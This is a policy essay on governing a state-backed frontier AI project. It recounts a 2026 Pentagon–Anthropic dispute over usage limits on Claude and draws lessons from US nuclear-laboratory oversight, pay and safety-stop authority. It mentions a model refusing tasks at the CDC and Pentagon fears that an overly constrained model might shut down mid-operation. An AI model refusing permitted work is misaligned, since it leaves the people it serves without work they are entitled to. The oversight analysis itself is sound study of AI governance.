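In 2026 the US government had a similar argument with a private company. The Cairo Review describes it as a dispute over who defines the boundaries between lawful, safe and strategically necessary use.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform that autumn and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

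On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's abilities and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

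Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

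**The Pentagon's case.** Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Michael said that at a December meeting the company had expected officers to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which would be impractical during a battle. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can decline military business but can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, voters can hold a president, but not Amodei, responsible for how the country fights.

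The Pentagon also argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic's models. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed receptive. One called the technology "a fundamental black box", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought "lawful" was a weak limit on surveillance because existing law hadn't anticipated what AI would make possible. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) stresses that the company never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. The company objected to being punished under a law against sabotage for its public statements and its negotiating position.

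The technical evidence mostly favored Anthropic. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it couldn't alter the deployed model or shut it down. The two limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. During the case, the government shifted its emphasis from the risk that Anthropic might switch Claude off to the risk that the company might tamper with a future version. But a model can also refuse a task because of its training, without any action by the company. That had happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, so the military had some reason to worry about refusals.

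The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should set limits on the use of force in the long run. But that argument doesn't justify punishing a supplier that offered to leave, and a general demand for "all lawful uses" doesn't address a specific warning that the product isn't good enough.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the sanctions on 26 March. In Washington, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was fighting Iran at the time. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in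 Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed it was using these tools there, with humans making the final decisions.

The final rulings also conflict. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. She ruled against the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, but noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. On 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

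On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon had used Claude to analyze intelligence through a system called Maven, but by early October it had switched to other companies' models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The switch took about seven months. If a single national project had built the only comparable model, the Pentagon would have had no alternative and a much stronger reason to demand control of it. The Cairo Review predicts that any government whose military comes to depend on frontier models will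 want guaranteed access and the right to override the developer.

### The same dispute with a different developer

If the Energy Department had trained Claude and set the same two limits, Hegseth couldn't have complained about unelected executives, because the limits would have been government policy. He also couldn't have blacklisted another department. He would have taken the matter to the president, who was on his side in February 2026.

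The energy secretary could then have argued, resigned or complied, and the evidence from that week points to compliance. Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post, and the NNSA issued stop-work orders to Anthropic within days, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. The department probably would not have sued, since a department has no free-speech rights against the president. Anthropic kept its limits partly because it was outside the government and could afford to lose it as a customer.

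A civilian agency would have done better if Congress had written the limits into law. The president can quickly overrule an energy secretary, but would need Congress to repeal a statutory ban on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Lilienthal won in 1948 because Truman agreed with him, but Lilienthal's successors had no legal way to refuse when Truman and then Eisenhower wanted something else.

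A GOCO operator would have less power than Anthropic to restrict how the model is used. Its contract would stop it from determining basic policy, and the government would already own the weights, so the operator couldn't attach conditions to their use. Objections based on the company's values, like Anthropic's, would have no place. But the operator's engineers could still say that the model wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the sponsor would have good reasons to listen.

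The operator could also refuse new work or give up the contract, though institutions seldom do. In 1990 most University of California professors who voted on the question wanted the university to stop managing the weapons laboratories, but its governing board renewed the contracts.

Under direct military control, the dispute might never have become public. A researcher who thought the model was too unreliable would have told a superior, who might not have told anyone else.

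### Splitting the roles

A government can divide control of a program between civilian and military bodies. The US Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear weapons, and the armed forces were responsible for using them. A frontier AI project could divide development and use the same way, with clearer rules about the handover.

In the simplest version, a civilian agency trains the model and makes separate release decisions for the public and the military. A model that finds flaws in computer networks might be suitable for trained military operators but too dangerous for everyone else. Each military release would list the uses the agency had tested and the uses the law forbids. It would also name an official who can grant exceptions at any hour, which would address the Pentagon's complaint about having to phone a company. Every new version would need a new release, because a model that passed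 its tests may behave differently after more training.

This arrangement is weak because the military would hold its own copy and could ignore the list. The civilian agency could enforce its limits if it instead kept the weights and let the military use the model over a secure connection, which is roughly what Lilienthal wanted for bombs. But submarines and forward units often have poor connections, and commanders would fear losing access when they needed it most. They would probably press for their own copy at the first serious crisis, as they pressed for custody of bombs during the Korean War.

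A third option is to have two programs. When Congress created NASA in 1958, it left military space work with the Defense Department, so each side could build what it needed. The separation weakened when both had to use the Space Shuttle. The Air Force's requirements shaped the size of the cargo bay and the design of the wings, and the military went back largely to its own rockets after the Challenger accident in 1986. Two frontier AI programs would need two sets of chips and two teams, and there may not be enough top researchers for both. The government could instead have one director report to both a civilian agency and a military service, as it does in the Navy's reactor program.

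| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What would show it working | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency delivers approved versions | Both | The agency sometimes refuses a release and the refusal lasts | Exceptions become routine, or the agency never refuses |
| Civilian agency runs the model for the military | The agency | Service holds up in exercises and emergencies | The military demands a copy or builds a replacement |
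| Separate civilian and military programs | Each holds its own | The civilian program keeps its chips and staff in a crisis | One program takes over the other's resources |

An agency could start collecting this evidence before a crisis by recording each military request, how long it took to answer, and whether anyone later reversed the answer. A long record without refusals would be ambiguous, since the military might have asked only for sensible things or the civilians might have stopped objecting. Exercises could help show which is true. Officials could submit a request that clearly breaks the rules and see whether the agency refuses it, and whether it still refuses after a call from the defense secretary.

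The Pentagon's move away from Claude also offers a test of whether a developer should be able to refuse military uses of its models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. If the Pentagon tries such models in autonomous weapons and they fail in the ways Amodei predicted, the case for letting developers refuse will look much stronger. If they work reliably, his warning about autonomous weapons will look too cautious, though their reliability would not address his worry about surveillance.

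## What the national laboratory disputes show about technical competence

The Pentagon and Anthropic's dispute was partly about a technical question, whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A government with its own frontier AI project would constantly face questions like that and would need people who could answer them. Supporters of the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model think an outside employer protects expert judgment. Skeptics expect that protection to fade as officials supervise the operator more closely, or pay it to hit narrow targets, until the experts mostly do as they're told.

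Americans have argued about this at the nuclear laboratories for more than thirty years. According to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), a congressional commission found more than 50 earlier studies of the Energy Department's laboratories, which repeated much the same criticisms and recommendations.

### Too many rules, then too many leaks

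In 1994 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked a task force under former Motorola head Robert Galvin what ten of the laboratories should do after the Cold War. The task force reported in 1995 that contractors no longer really operated them. Department orders imposed about 30,000 requirements on certain large laboratories, and each laboratory went through 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year. After an employee of one contractor had a car accident, everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive driving lessons. At least 12 layers of management separated the assistant secretary for defense programs from bench scientists.

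Galvin's group wanted to turn most of the laboratories into a nonprofit corporation. The president would choose its board, and the Energy Department would be its customer. The group expected this to make the laboratories 20 to 50% more effective, but that forecast seems to have rested mainly on guesses by people who worked there. The department agreed to cut back its orders and audits but was "not persuaded" by the corporate model, according to the American Institute of Physics.

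Four years later the complaint was nearly the opposite. Allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs led President Clinton to ask the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) for a review. A four-member panel chaired by former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in 90 days. The panel admired the department's science but thought the department had "the worst security record on secrecy" its members had ever come across. It blamed laboratory scientists as well as bureaucrats, and described "an arrogant disregard for authority".

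Rudman's panel concluded that the Energy Department couldn't reform itself. It offered Congress a choice between a semi-autonomous weapons agency inside the department and an independent agency like NASA. All four members agreed that the Defense Department should never take over the laboratories. More than a third of the Senate attended the hearing, AIP reported, and support for changes was widespread. Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) opened in 2000. By then the espionage case seemed too weak to justify the reaction to it. Prosecutors never charged the main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, with giving secrets to China, and he pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling secret data.

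The Galvin panel criticized excessive oversight and the Rudman panel criticized weak security, but both found overlapping chains of command in which nobody was clearly responsible. The new agency was supposed to fix this. In 2002, however, the Commission on Science and Security, which the next energy secretary had asked to review the laboratories, still found so many layers of headquarters, field offices and contractors that it was difficult to hold anyone accountable. It also found that scientists and security staff had largely stopped cooperating. The commission wanted each laboratory director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer, with fewer federal staff and a firm commitment to the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model.

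### For-profit operators and higher fees

Los Alamos was soon in trouble again, this time over missing equipment and misused purchase cards. In 2003 Congress required competition for the three laboratory contracts that the University of California had held for 50 to 65 years (Eklund and Oakley, 2007, *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC*). The university kept the Lawrence Berkeley contract without partners. To keep the weapons laboratories, it formed for-profit consortia with companies including the engineering firm Bechtel. These consortia took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007.

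The new contracts cost much more. According to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the university had received less than $10 million a year for each laboratory. NNSA raised the fees to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore to attract industrial bidders. Pension contributions and a New Mexico tax that the university hadn't had to pay raised costs further. Livermore's director estimated the extra overhead there at $130 million a year, while the council's committee put it at $70 million.

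Many scientists thought the laboratories had declined and blamed the new operators. A Los Alamos physicist complained of needing three or four signatures, plus half a page of justification, to take a laptop home. Staff at all three weapons laboratories said they were doing fewer experiments because each one needed so many approvals. The National Research Council committee titled its chapter on the subject "Broken Relationship".

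But the committee couldn't find evidence that the fees had caused the damage. It asked dozens of scientists and engineers for examples of managers distorting research to earn a higher fee, and nobody gave one. Many of the worst problems also existed at Sandia, where the contract hadn't changed. This is some of the best evidence in the argument, because it compares laboratories with the same sponsor. The comparison suggests that the changeover wasn't to blame, but it doesn't show that for-profit operation is harmless, because Sandia was also run by a for-profit company, Lockheed Martin.

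Los Alamos has since returned to nonprofit management. After the consortium lost the contract following the 2014 waste accident, the department awarded Triad a ten-year contract worth $25 billion, according to *UC retains management of Los Alamos nuclear laboratory with new contract* (Sekar, 2018). NNSA had first proposed fees of up to $30 million a year. It raised the ceiling to $50 million after potential bidders complained, according to Exchange Monitor. Livermore is still run by its consortium, which earned almost the same share of its possible fee as Triad in 2025. NNSA's grades don't show a large difference in performance between the two types of operator.

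### From "dysfunctional" to improved

In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores weapons uranium. Congress, already frustrated with NNSA, set up an advisory panel on the grounds that "the status quo is not working", as quoted at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led the panel.

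The panel reported in November 2014. Augustine (2016) wrote in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* that it found the American nuclear deterrent sound and the technical work often excellent, but the management not nearly as good. He told Congress that "dysfunctional relationships" between the government and its operators had encouraged officials to check transactions instead of concentrating on the mission. Making NNSA semi-autonomous had also left the agency and the department with separate headquarters staffs whose jobs overlapped. The panel therefore wanted to undo part of the 1999 reform, according to Exchange Monitor's *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE*. It also wanted to change how the government paid contractors.

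Congress kept NNSA within the Department of Energy. The department drafted two model contracts that gave laboratories more responsibility, and signed one of them with SLAC, the accelerator laboratory that Stanford runs. The National Academies heard that department staff then resisted using such contracts elsewhere.

The National Academies' *Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA Laboratories* (2015) took up a narrower question from Congress. Other agencies had paid for $1.66 billion of work at the weapons laboratories and the Nevada test site in 2013, about a fifth of the total budget, so perhaps they should share the job of sponsoring them. The committee judged this idea against six principles:

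- a clearly defined mission
- clear lines of authority and accountability
- the ability to recruit and keep talented people
- competition with other research providers
- regular strategic contact between the laboratories and the agencies that use them
- continual checks on cost

Shared sponsorship was weak on authority, and the committee found no evidence that the other agencies wanted to become sponsors. It recommended keeping the Energy Department as sole sponsor and giving the other agencies a formal say in planning. The same reasoning counts against an AI project that answers equally to the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Each agency might want the model, but the operator would have several bosses and no obvious way to settle their disagreements.

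Congress also ordered a four-and-a-half-year study of whether NNSA was acting on Augustine and Mies's advice. The National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report* found that the agency hadn't defined success and had no way to measure it. Burdensome rules were a common complaint, but nobody had described them precisely enough to fix them.

In 2019, NNSA worked with its contractors to identify 91 burdensome requirements, including 33 on security and 14 on safety, and promised to review 16 of them that year. The National Academies panel concluded in 2020 that the relationship with contractors was no longer dysfunctional, especially among senior managers. But some bench scientists still didn't know whose permission they needed, and contractor staff still expected to be blamed if anything went wrong.

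In 2022 six reviewers working for NNSA made 18 recommendations based on about 250 interviews with current and former leaders, according to Exchange Monitor. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that the reviewers saw paying contractors for completing a list of milestones written by the agency as a major part of the conflict. They also wanted contracts to run for five years, with five-year extensions for good performance.

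Contract length affects competence because a change of operator can remove experienced managers. Most laboratory staff keep their jobs when the operator changes, but Sandia lost all its top managers and many middle managers in its 2017 change. NNSA has since tried longer terms. In 2024 it offered the new operator of Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, five years with options for another fifteen.

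There has been no comparable reform since then, but the federal side has become much less stable. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed more than 300 NNSA employees, by most press accounts, and reversed nearly all the dismissals within days. During the government shutdown that October, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 employees and kept fewer than 400 at work. The laboratories' contractor employees mostly kept working, paid from funds already in hand. That continuity is an advantage of contractor operation, but the dismissals and furloughs show how quickly a laboratory can lose its federal supervisors.

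### How supervision displaces judgment

The panels describe a fairly similar process, in which officials who can't tell whether a physics result is right check what they can, such as whether the physicist got permission to travel. Auditors told Galvin's task force that they concentrated on procedure because they saw so little finished product to judge. The panels call this transactional oversight, meaning that officials approve purchases, visits and experiments one at a time when they should be asking whether the laboratory's work is any good.

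Fear of blame makes the problem worse, because an official who approves something that goes wrong may suffer for it, while a delay hurts somebody else. Officials are therefore always tempted to ask for one more review. The 2020 panel thought the laboratories' own managers had also imposed some, and perhaps many, of the rules that scientists resented, often because those managers expected NNSA to want them. Scientists who asked where a rule came from usually couldn't find out.

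The laboratories' work for other agencies requires repeated approvals. In 2013 the three weapons laboratories and the Nevada test site had 2,135 such projects under way, half of them worth less than $100,000. A small project needed the same review as a large one, and every new phase or installment of money needed another review. The National Research Council found that the contracting officers who ruled on requests generally weren't experts in the subject and had no common standard for how much risk to accept. At Livermore a request took about 32 working days, and roughly two-thirds of that time was typically spent on steps inside the laboratory.

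Unclear lines of authority between headquarters and the field offices cause more delay. A program office in Washington may want an experiment done quickly while a safety or security office wants more paperwork, and the field office has to deal with both demands. Augustine and Mies's panel found people who treated their own specialty as the mission. If nobody below the head of the agency can settle the dispute, a small technical disagreement can reach the laboratory director, and sometimes Congress.

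Fees could distort judgment in a different way. In the early 2010s, about 70% of the fee at Los Alamos and Livermore depended on yearly ratings, and only 6 to 10% of that part, or about 4 to 7% of the total, depended directly on the quality of science and engineering. A manager who cared only about the fee would have put much more effort into schedules and paperwork. But the committee that worked this out found no sign that managers behaved that way, and NNSA's leaders told it that the fee wasn't a significant motivator. The 2022 reviewers put more blame on the fees. Both could be right, because arguing over milestones every year can damage a relationship without changing what scientists study.

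Close supervision doesn't always harm expertise. Augustine praised Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Energy Department program behind the Navy's nuclear propulsion, for "world class performance". Its government engineers supervise contractors in great detail, but they know reactors about as well as the contractors do. The praise isn't entirely independent, because a former director of the program sat on the panel. Even so, the example suggests that supervisors do more damage when they lack technical knowledge than when they supervise closely.

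### What the panels measured

Much of the evidence comes from people describing their own workplaces, and some of the most striking claims have the least behind them:

| Finding | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Fees rose from under $10 million each to about $60 million and $40 million | Contract figures |
| 6 to 10% of the at-risk fee depended on scientific quality | Contract terms |
| Approving outside work took about 32 working days at Livermore | The laboratory's own tracking |
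| 72% of the 91 burdensome rules came from the Energy Department or NNSA | A list that contractors helped to compile |
| About 4% of Los Alamos staff left each year | One senior scientist's account |
| Senior scientists spent up to 20% of their time on administrative work | Estimates by some of those scientists |
| Efficiency at Livermore had at least halved in two decades | One employee's written comment |
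| Relations with contractors had improved by 2020 | Interviews and site visits, without a baseline |

The interviews are still some evidence, because panels with different members heard similar complaints over 25 years. But unhappy employees are probably more likely to volunteer examples, and many panel members had run the institutions they were judging. Augustine, for example, was running Lockheed Martin's predecessor when it won the Sandia contract. He may still be right about NNSA, but this is a reason to look for quantitative evidence too.

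The numbers support the claim that supervision took up the laboratories' time and money, but not that it made the experts' conclusions worse. The 2013 committee heard of one recent case in which NNSA headquarters tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgment about how to carry out a task, and a congressional report later opposed the order. One case is weak evidence of a general decline. Don Cook, who ran NNSA's weapons programs at the time, said he was pleased with the laboratories' science. "Good people do good work if you don't mess with them," he told Exchange Monitor. He was not a neutral judge either, since the criticism was partly of his own agency.

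Recruitment figures were also less alarming than the complaints. A Livermore manager who mainly hired computing specialists said that the share of candidates accepting offers had fallen from 98% to about 80%, but 80% was normal for the laboratory as a whole. Los Alamos had more postdoctoral researchers than ever. Since then the workforce has grown quickly, and by 2020 more than 40% of technical staff in several key areas had been at their laboratory for less than five years. Even excellent new staff have less experience to draw on when an official asks them to do something unwise.

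### Why the Office of Science has fewer complaints

The Energy Department's Office of Science sponsors ten other laboratories, and contractors run nearly all its research under similar contracts and the same department orders. The National Research Council nevertheless found that these laboratories worked more smoothly and cheaply, and that outside agencies were happier with them.

One explanation is that the Office of Science laboratories do less dangerous and less secret work. Most of them don't handle plutonium, and a leak from a particle physics laboratory would rarely do serious harm to national security. This must account for some of the difference, but it can't easily account for all of it, because two of these laboratories, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, also do a lot of national security work. In 2012 other security agencies provided about 16% of Oak Ridge's funding and 24% of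 Pacific Northwest's.

The office also plans differently. Its headquarters meets with each laboratory every year and approves a broad range of outside work in advance, so officials don't have to start from scratch on each project. Its field offices are small. Its leaders include people whom scientists recognize as colleagues, and a physicist is more likely to accept a refusal from someone who understood the proposal. The committee thought that having such leaders might explain part of the office's success.

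The comparison has weaknesses. The committee mostly heard about the Office of Science from one of its officials, one of its site managers and managers of two of its laboratories, all of whom had reasons to describe it favorably. The committee also did not independently compare costs. On the other hand, Galvin's task force heard the same complaints in 1995 from laboratories including Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. If those complaints have since faded, heavy supervision isn't an inevitable result of GOCO, and a sponsor can reduce it.

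An AI project would resemble the weapons laboratories more than a particle accelerator. Spies would target its model weights, and politicians would react to a leak much as they did in 1999. After the first scandal, its sponsor would probably have to work hard to keep the Office of Science's habits.

### Who could afford the experts

Pay is a much bigger problem for AI than it was for the nuclear laboratories, because AI companies pay far more than the government normally allows.

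| Position | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Average OpenAI employee, 2025 | About $1.5 million in stock, on top of salary |
| Employee of a federal contractor, 2025 | The government normally reimburses no more than $671,000 |
| Federal employee in a specially approved critical post | About $250,000, or more if the president agrees |
| Federal employee on the main pay scale | A little under $200,000 |

The Wall Street Journal reported the OpenAI figure at the end of 2025. It is an average over the whole company, including people who do no research, and a few very large awards probably pull it up. Stock can also lose value. But leading researchers earn far more than the average, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered one about $250 million over several years. A well-known researcher who joined the government could easily give up 90% of their income.

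An operator can pay staff more than the contractor limit from its own funds, but in practice operators don't pay much more. In 2025, the UC Regents expected to spend about $3.3 million on the university's share of staff compensation at Los Alamos and Livermore that the government wouldn't reimburse. If an operator wanted to pay a researcher $1.5 million, the government would reimburse $671,000 and the operator would have to pay the other $829,000. The university's $3.3 million would cover that difference for about four researchers. Triad's entire 2025 award fee at Los Alamos, about $25 million, would cover it for about 30.

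With the exceptions that agencies can make for scientists and engineers, a contractor could offer salaries close to those of a private laboratory, though not shares that might double in value. Without the exceptions, it could still pay more than three times the main federal scale. Contractor operation therefore helps with hiring, but most of the advantage for AI comes from the exceptions.

Overseers are harder to pay for because they have to be federal employees, who get the lowest pay in the table. The management and operating rules don't let contractors supervise the government's own decisions. The operator would therefore probably know much more than its supervisors. The nuclear record suggests that officials who couldn't judge a training run would ask for more forms, and that researchers who hated forms would go back to industry.

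A government doesn't need as many experts as the operator. NNSA has about 1,900 federal employees for more than 55,000 contractor staff, or one for every 29. At that ratio, a project with 2,000 people would have about 70 overseers, many of whom would deal with buildings, security and purchasing. Perhaps 30 would need to understand frontier AI research. Paying each of those 30 as much as $1.5 million a year would cost $45 million a year, less than 1% of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion. Persuading Congress to pay 30 officials several times the president's salary would be harder than finding the money.

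Some people would accept lower pay, as they have at the UK's AI Security Institute. A government could also borrow experts. The 2015 committee suggested bringing technically trained staff into NNSA on loan from other agencies. In AI, most of the best candidates work at the companies, and someone who expects to return to OpenAI in a year may not want to embarrass it.

Another solution is to have a second group of experts, as the US nuclear weapons program does. Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads, and each reviews the other's work. Officials who can't settle a technical question themselves can at least see where the two laboratories disagree. A state-backed AI project could pay a smaller team elsewhere to test its models and reanalyze its training results. Giving that team access to the weights would add some security risk, but the team might catch errors that the operator and the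 officials would miss.

Overseeing an AI project would be easier than overseeing the nuclear laboratories in one respect, because anyone with access to a model can test it right away. The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so officials rely on simulations and expert judgment to know that warheads work. The sponsor of an AI project could judge much of the operator's work by its results. Safety would be harder to judge, because a model can behave well in tests and badly in use, and interpreting the tests takes the kind of researcher the government would struggle to hire.

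### What would settle the question

The Energy Department could learn a lot by comparing laboratories that have the same parent but different sponsors. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley for the Office of Science and helps to run Livermore, less than an hour's drive away, for NNSA. Both do unclassified computing research, which involves no plutonium and little secrecy. The department could compare how long approvals take for that work, how many hours researchers spend on paperwork, and how many job candidates decline offers and why. If Livermore were much slower on the same kind of research, NNSA's supervision would be the most likely cause. If the two were similar, the weapons laboratories' troubles would probably come from hazards and secrecy, and an AI project should expect some of the same troubles.

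A trial would be better still. For more than a decade NNSA has let its Kansas City plant follow ordinary industrial and government standards instead of some department rules. This has apparently worked, but NNSA hasn't extended the practice to other sites. It could extend it to low-hazard, unclassified work at one laboratory at a time and record accidents, costs and delays before and after each change.

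None of this would measure the quality of expert judgment, which matters most for AI, but a project could measure it directly. Before each major test, the operator's researchers and the government's overseers would separately write down what they expected the model to do, and somebody would later check whose predictions were more accurate. The sponsor could also plant a known flaw in a small model and see who finds it and who reports it. The government needs better experts if the operator's staff find the flaw and the overseers don't, and a different contract if the researchers find it but their managers don't report it until a milestone has passed.

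## Who has the authority to stop unsafe work

Finding a dangerous flaw in a model can prevent harm only if someone has the power to stop the work and the decision holds. In a state-backed project, the organization that wants the model finished would often hold that power. American nuclear and space programs have tried both giving one organization the jobs of building the technology and stopping unsafe work, and separating those jobs. Their record gives some idea of when a safety decision survives pressure to deliver.

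### The commission that promoted and regulated nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission, which already built the country's nuclear weapons, responsible for both encouraging companies to build nuclear power plants and licensing those plants as safe. From 1961 the licensing staff had a different director from the engineers who developed reactors, but the same five commissioners were in charge of both groups.

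The arrangement ran into trouble over emergency cooling. If a reactor loses its normal cooling water, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s companies were ordering much larger plants, but nobody had tested a backup system near full size. When engineers in Idaho tested a small model in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped before it could cool the simulated core. The commission issued interim rules that let licensing continue. At public hearings that began in 1972, critics showed that some of the government's own experts doubted the rules. The commission had also underfunded safety research on ordinary plants while spending heavily on its favorite project, the breeder reactor.

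Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reactor development and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. In March 1979 the new regulator ordered five plants to shut because their designers had miscalculated how the pipes would behave in an earthquake. Two weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, whose staff had largely come from the Atomic Energy Commission. The split gave the regulator the power to stop work, but changing how its staff used that power took much longer.

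The separation has also weakened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to authorize some test reactors without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and set a goal of starting three by 4 July 2026. The department therefore both promotes those reactors and judges their safety. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the regulator's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

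### A safety board that can recommend but not order

The 1974 split left out the nuclear weapons plants, and the Energy Department kept judging their safety itself. After years of revelations about their condition, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. It has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The department must let the board into its facilities and answer its recommendations, but it can reject them. If the board thinks a danger is severe or imminent, its recommendation also goes to the president, who decides whether to accept it. The board can't fine an operator or close a building.

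A body like this depends on information and publicity, so the 2018 fight over access mattered a great deal. In 2017 the board's own chairman, Sean Sullivan, had privately suggested to the White House that it abolish the board. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that let officials withhold draft documents and removed many less hazardous facilities from the board's reach. The order also defined "the public" as people outside a site's boundary, which would have left the board with little say over the safety of workers on site, including those closest to the plutonium.

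Board members objected at a series of public hearings. In December 2019, Congress sided with them by writing "prompt and unfettered access" into the law and making clear that the board's job covers workers too. The department then revised its order.

The board still can't give orders, and an access law doesn't help much if the board has too few members to use it. The board needs three members for a quorum. In 2025 it had two, so its staff could keep inspecting but it couldn't issue formal recommendations. The White House and the Senate can therefore stop a safety board from making formal recommendations by leaving its seats empty, without changing its legal powers.

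### The plutonium shutdown at Los Alamos

In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos put eight plutonium rods side by side on a table to photograph them. Pieces of plutonium that are too close together can start a chain reaction and release a lethal burst of radiation. No chain reaction started, but the staff then moved the rods apart by hand, although the rules required them to back away and call a specialist. Reaching in can set off the reaction because a hand reflects neutrons back into the metal.

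Many of the laboratory's specialists in preventing chain reactions left around that time, some because they thought managers didn't listen to them. Federal officials and the safety board's staff had warned about weak procedures and too few specialists well before the laboratory acted. On 27 June 2013 the director, Charles McMillan, paused most work in the plutonium building. Managers expected a fairly short break, but the laboratory restarted operations in stages and took more than three years to restore the full range of work.

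The man who stopped the work ran the organization that was supposed to produce the plutonium parts, and he stopped it before anyone was hurt. This suggests that producers will sometimes halt their own work. But he acted almost two years after the photograph, when the problems were too widespread for a short pause to fix. He had little financial reason to act sooner, since fee penalties for safety failings were small until something went badly wrong.

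The safety board could describe the problem but had no power to act on it. If it had been able to order a two-week stop in late 2011, the laboratory might have avoided the three-year stop. The laboratory might also have kept some of the specialists, because they would have had someone to take their side.

### One director for performance and safety

The Navy's reactor program is an exception to the apparent rule that authority over safety should be separate from responsibility for performance. Its director is responsible for both the performance and the safety of submarine reactors, and nobody else in the program can overrule the director on safety. President Reagan defined the director's role in a 1982 order when Admiral Hyman Rickover retired after more than thirty years in charge, and Congress later put it into law. The director must have a technical background in naval reactors and serves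 for eight years. The program's first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, and the Navy says the program has never had a reactor accident.

The eight-year term probably explains some of this. A director who approves a doubtful design will likely still be in office when it fails, and will outlast most of the politicians who wanted it quickly. The director is responsible for both performance and safety, but not for the fleet's schedule. An admiral who needs a submarine at sea next month can complain, but can't waive a reactor requirement.

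Having the same organization run a program and regulate its safety can help. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. Many investigators think that a leak led to an automatic reactor shutdown, and that the crew then couldn't restore power fast enough to reach the surface. The Navy's reactor program later changed its procedures so that crews could restart the reactor sooner. A regulator responsible only for the reactor might have been slower to see that a rule meant to protect it could cause the submarine to sink.

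An AI project would struggle to copy this. Naval reactors have changed gradually over seventy years, and the program trains its own people for decades. Nobody has thirty years' experience of frontier AI, and during an eight-year term a director would oversee several generations of models that work quite differently from the ones they learned on.

### NASA's independent technical authority

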